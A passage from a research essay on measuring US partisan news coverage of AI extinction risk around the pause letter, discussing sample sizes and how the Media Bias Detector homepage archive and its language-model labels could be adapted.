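Allaham and colleagues could probably make a first attempt at answering this with data they already have. Their American articles cover almost 15 months before the pause letter and about 19 months after it, but there are few of them. If a quarter of the 463 or so right-rated articles appeared before the letter, and 9.1% of those mentioned extinction, the estimate for right-leaning outlets before the letter would depend on about ten articles that mentioned it.

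*The Media Bias Detector* (Haider, Tohidi and colleagues, 2025) describes an archive that is the best source for the period since 2024. Five times a day since 1 January 2024, the archive has recorded the homepages of ten news sites, including Breitbart, Fox News, *HuffPost* and *The New York Times*. Language models label the 20 most prominent stories from each recording by topic, tone and political lean. The archive added eleven more sites in May 2025, including Newsmax and the *Daily Wire*. Because it has followed the original ten sites throughout with much the same labels, it could show whether they have grown apart since 2024.

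The system would need some additions to do this for extinction risk. It gives each article exactly one topic and defaults to politics when several fit, so it could easily classify a report on a senator's warning about human extinction only as politics. Someone would have to search the stored articles again with a separate question about extinction. The archive also covers only stories prominent enough for a homepage, so it would miss many columns and short items.

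Haider and colleagues plan to extend their records to the years before 2024 using old homepages from the Internet Archive, which could allow the same outlets to be compared before and after 2023. They also warn that the commercial language models they rely on may become unavailable. If a new model labelled the older articles, it would have to relabel the later ones too, because a difference between the models could otherwise be mistaken for a change in coverage.
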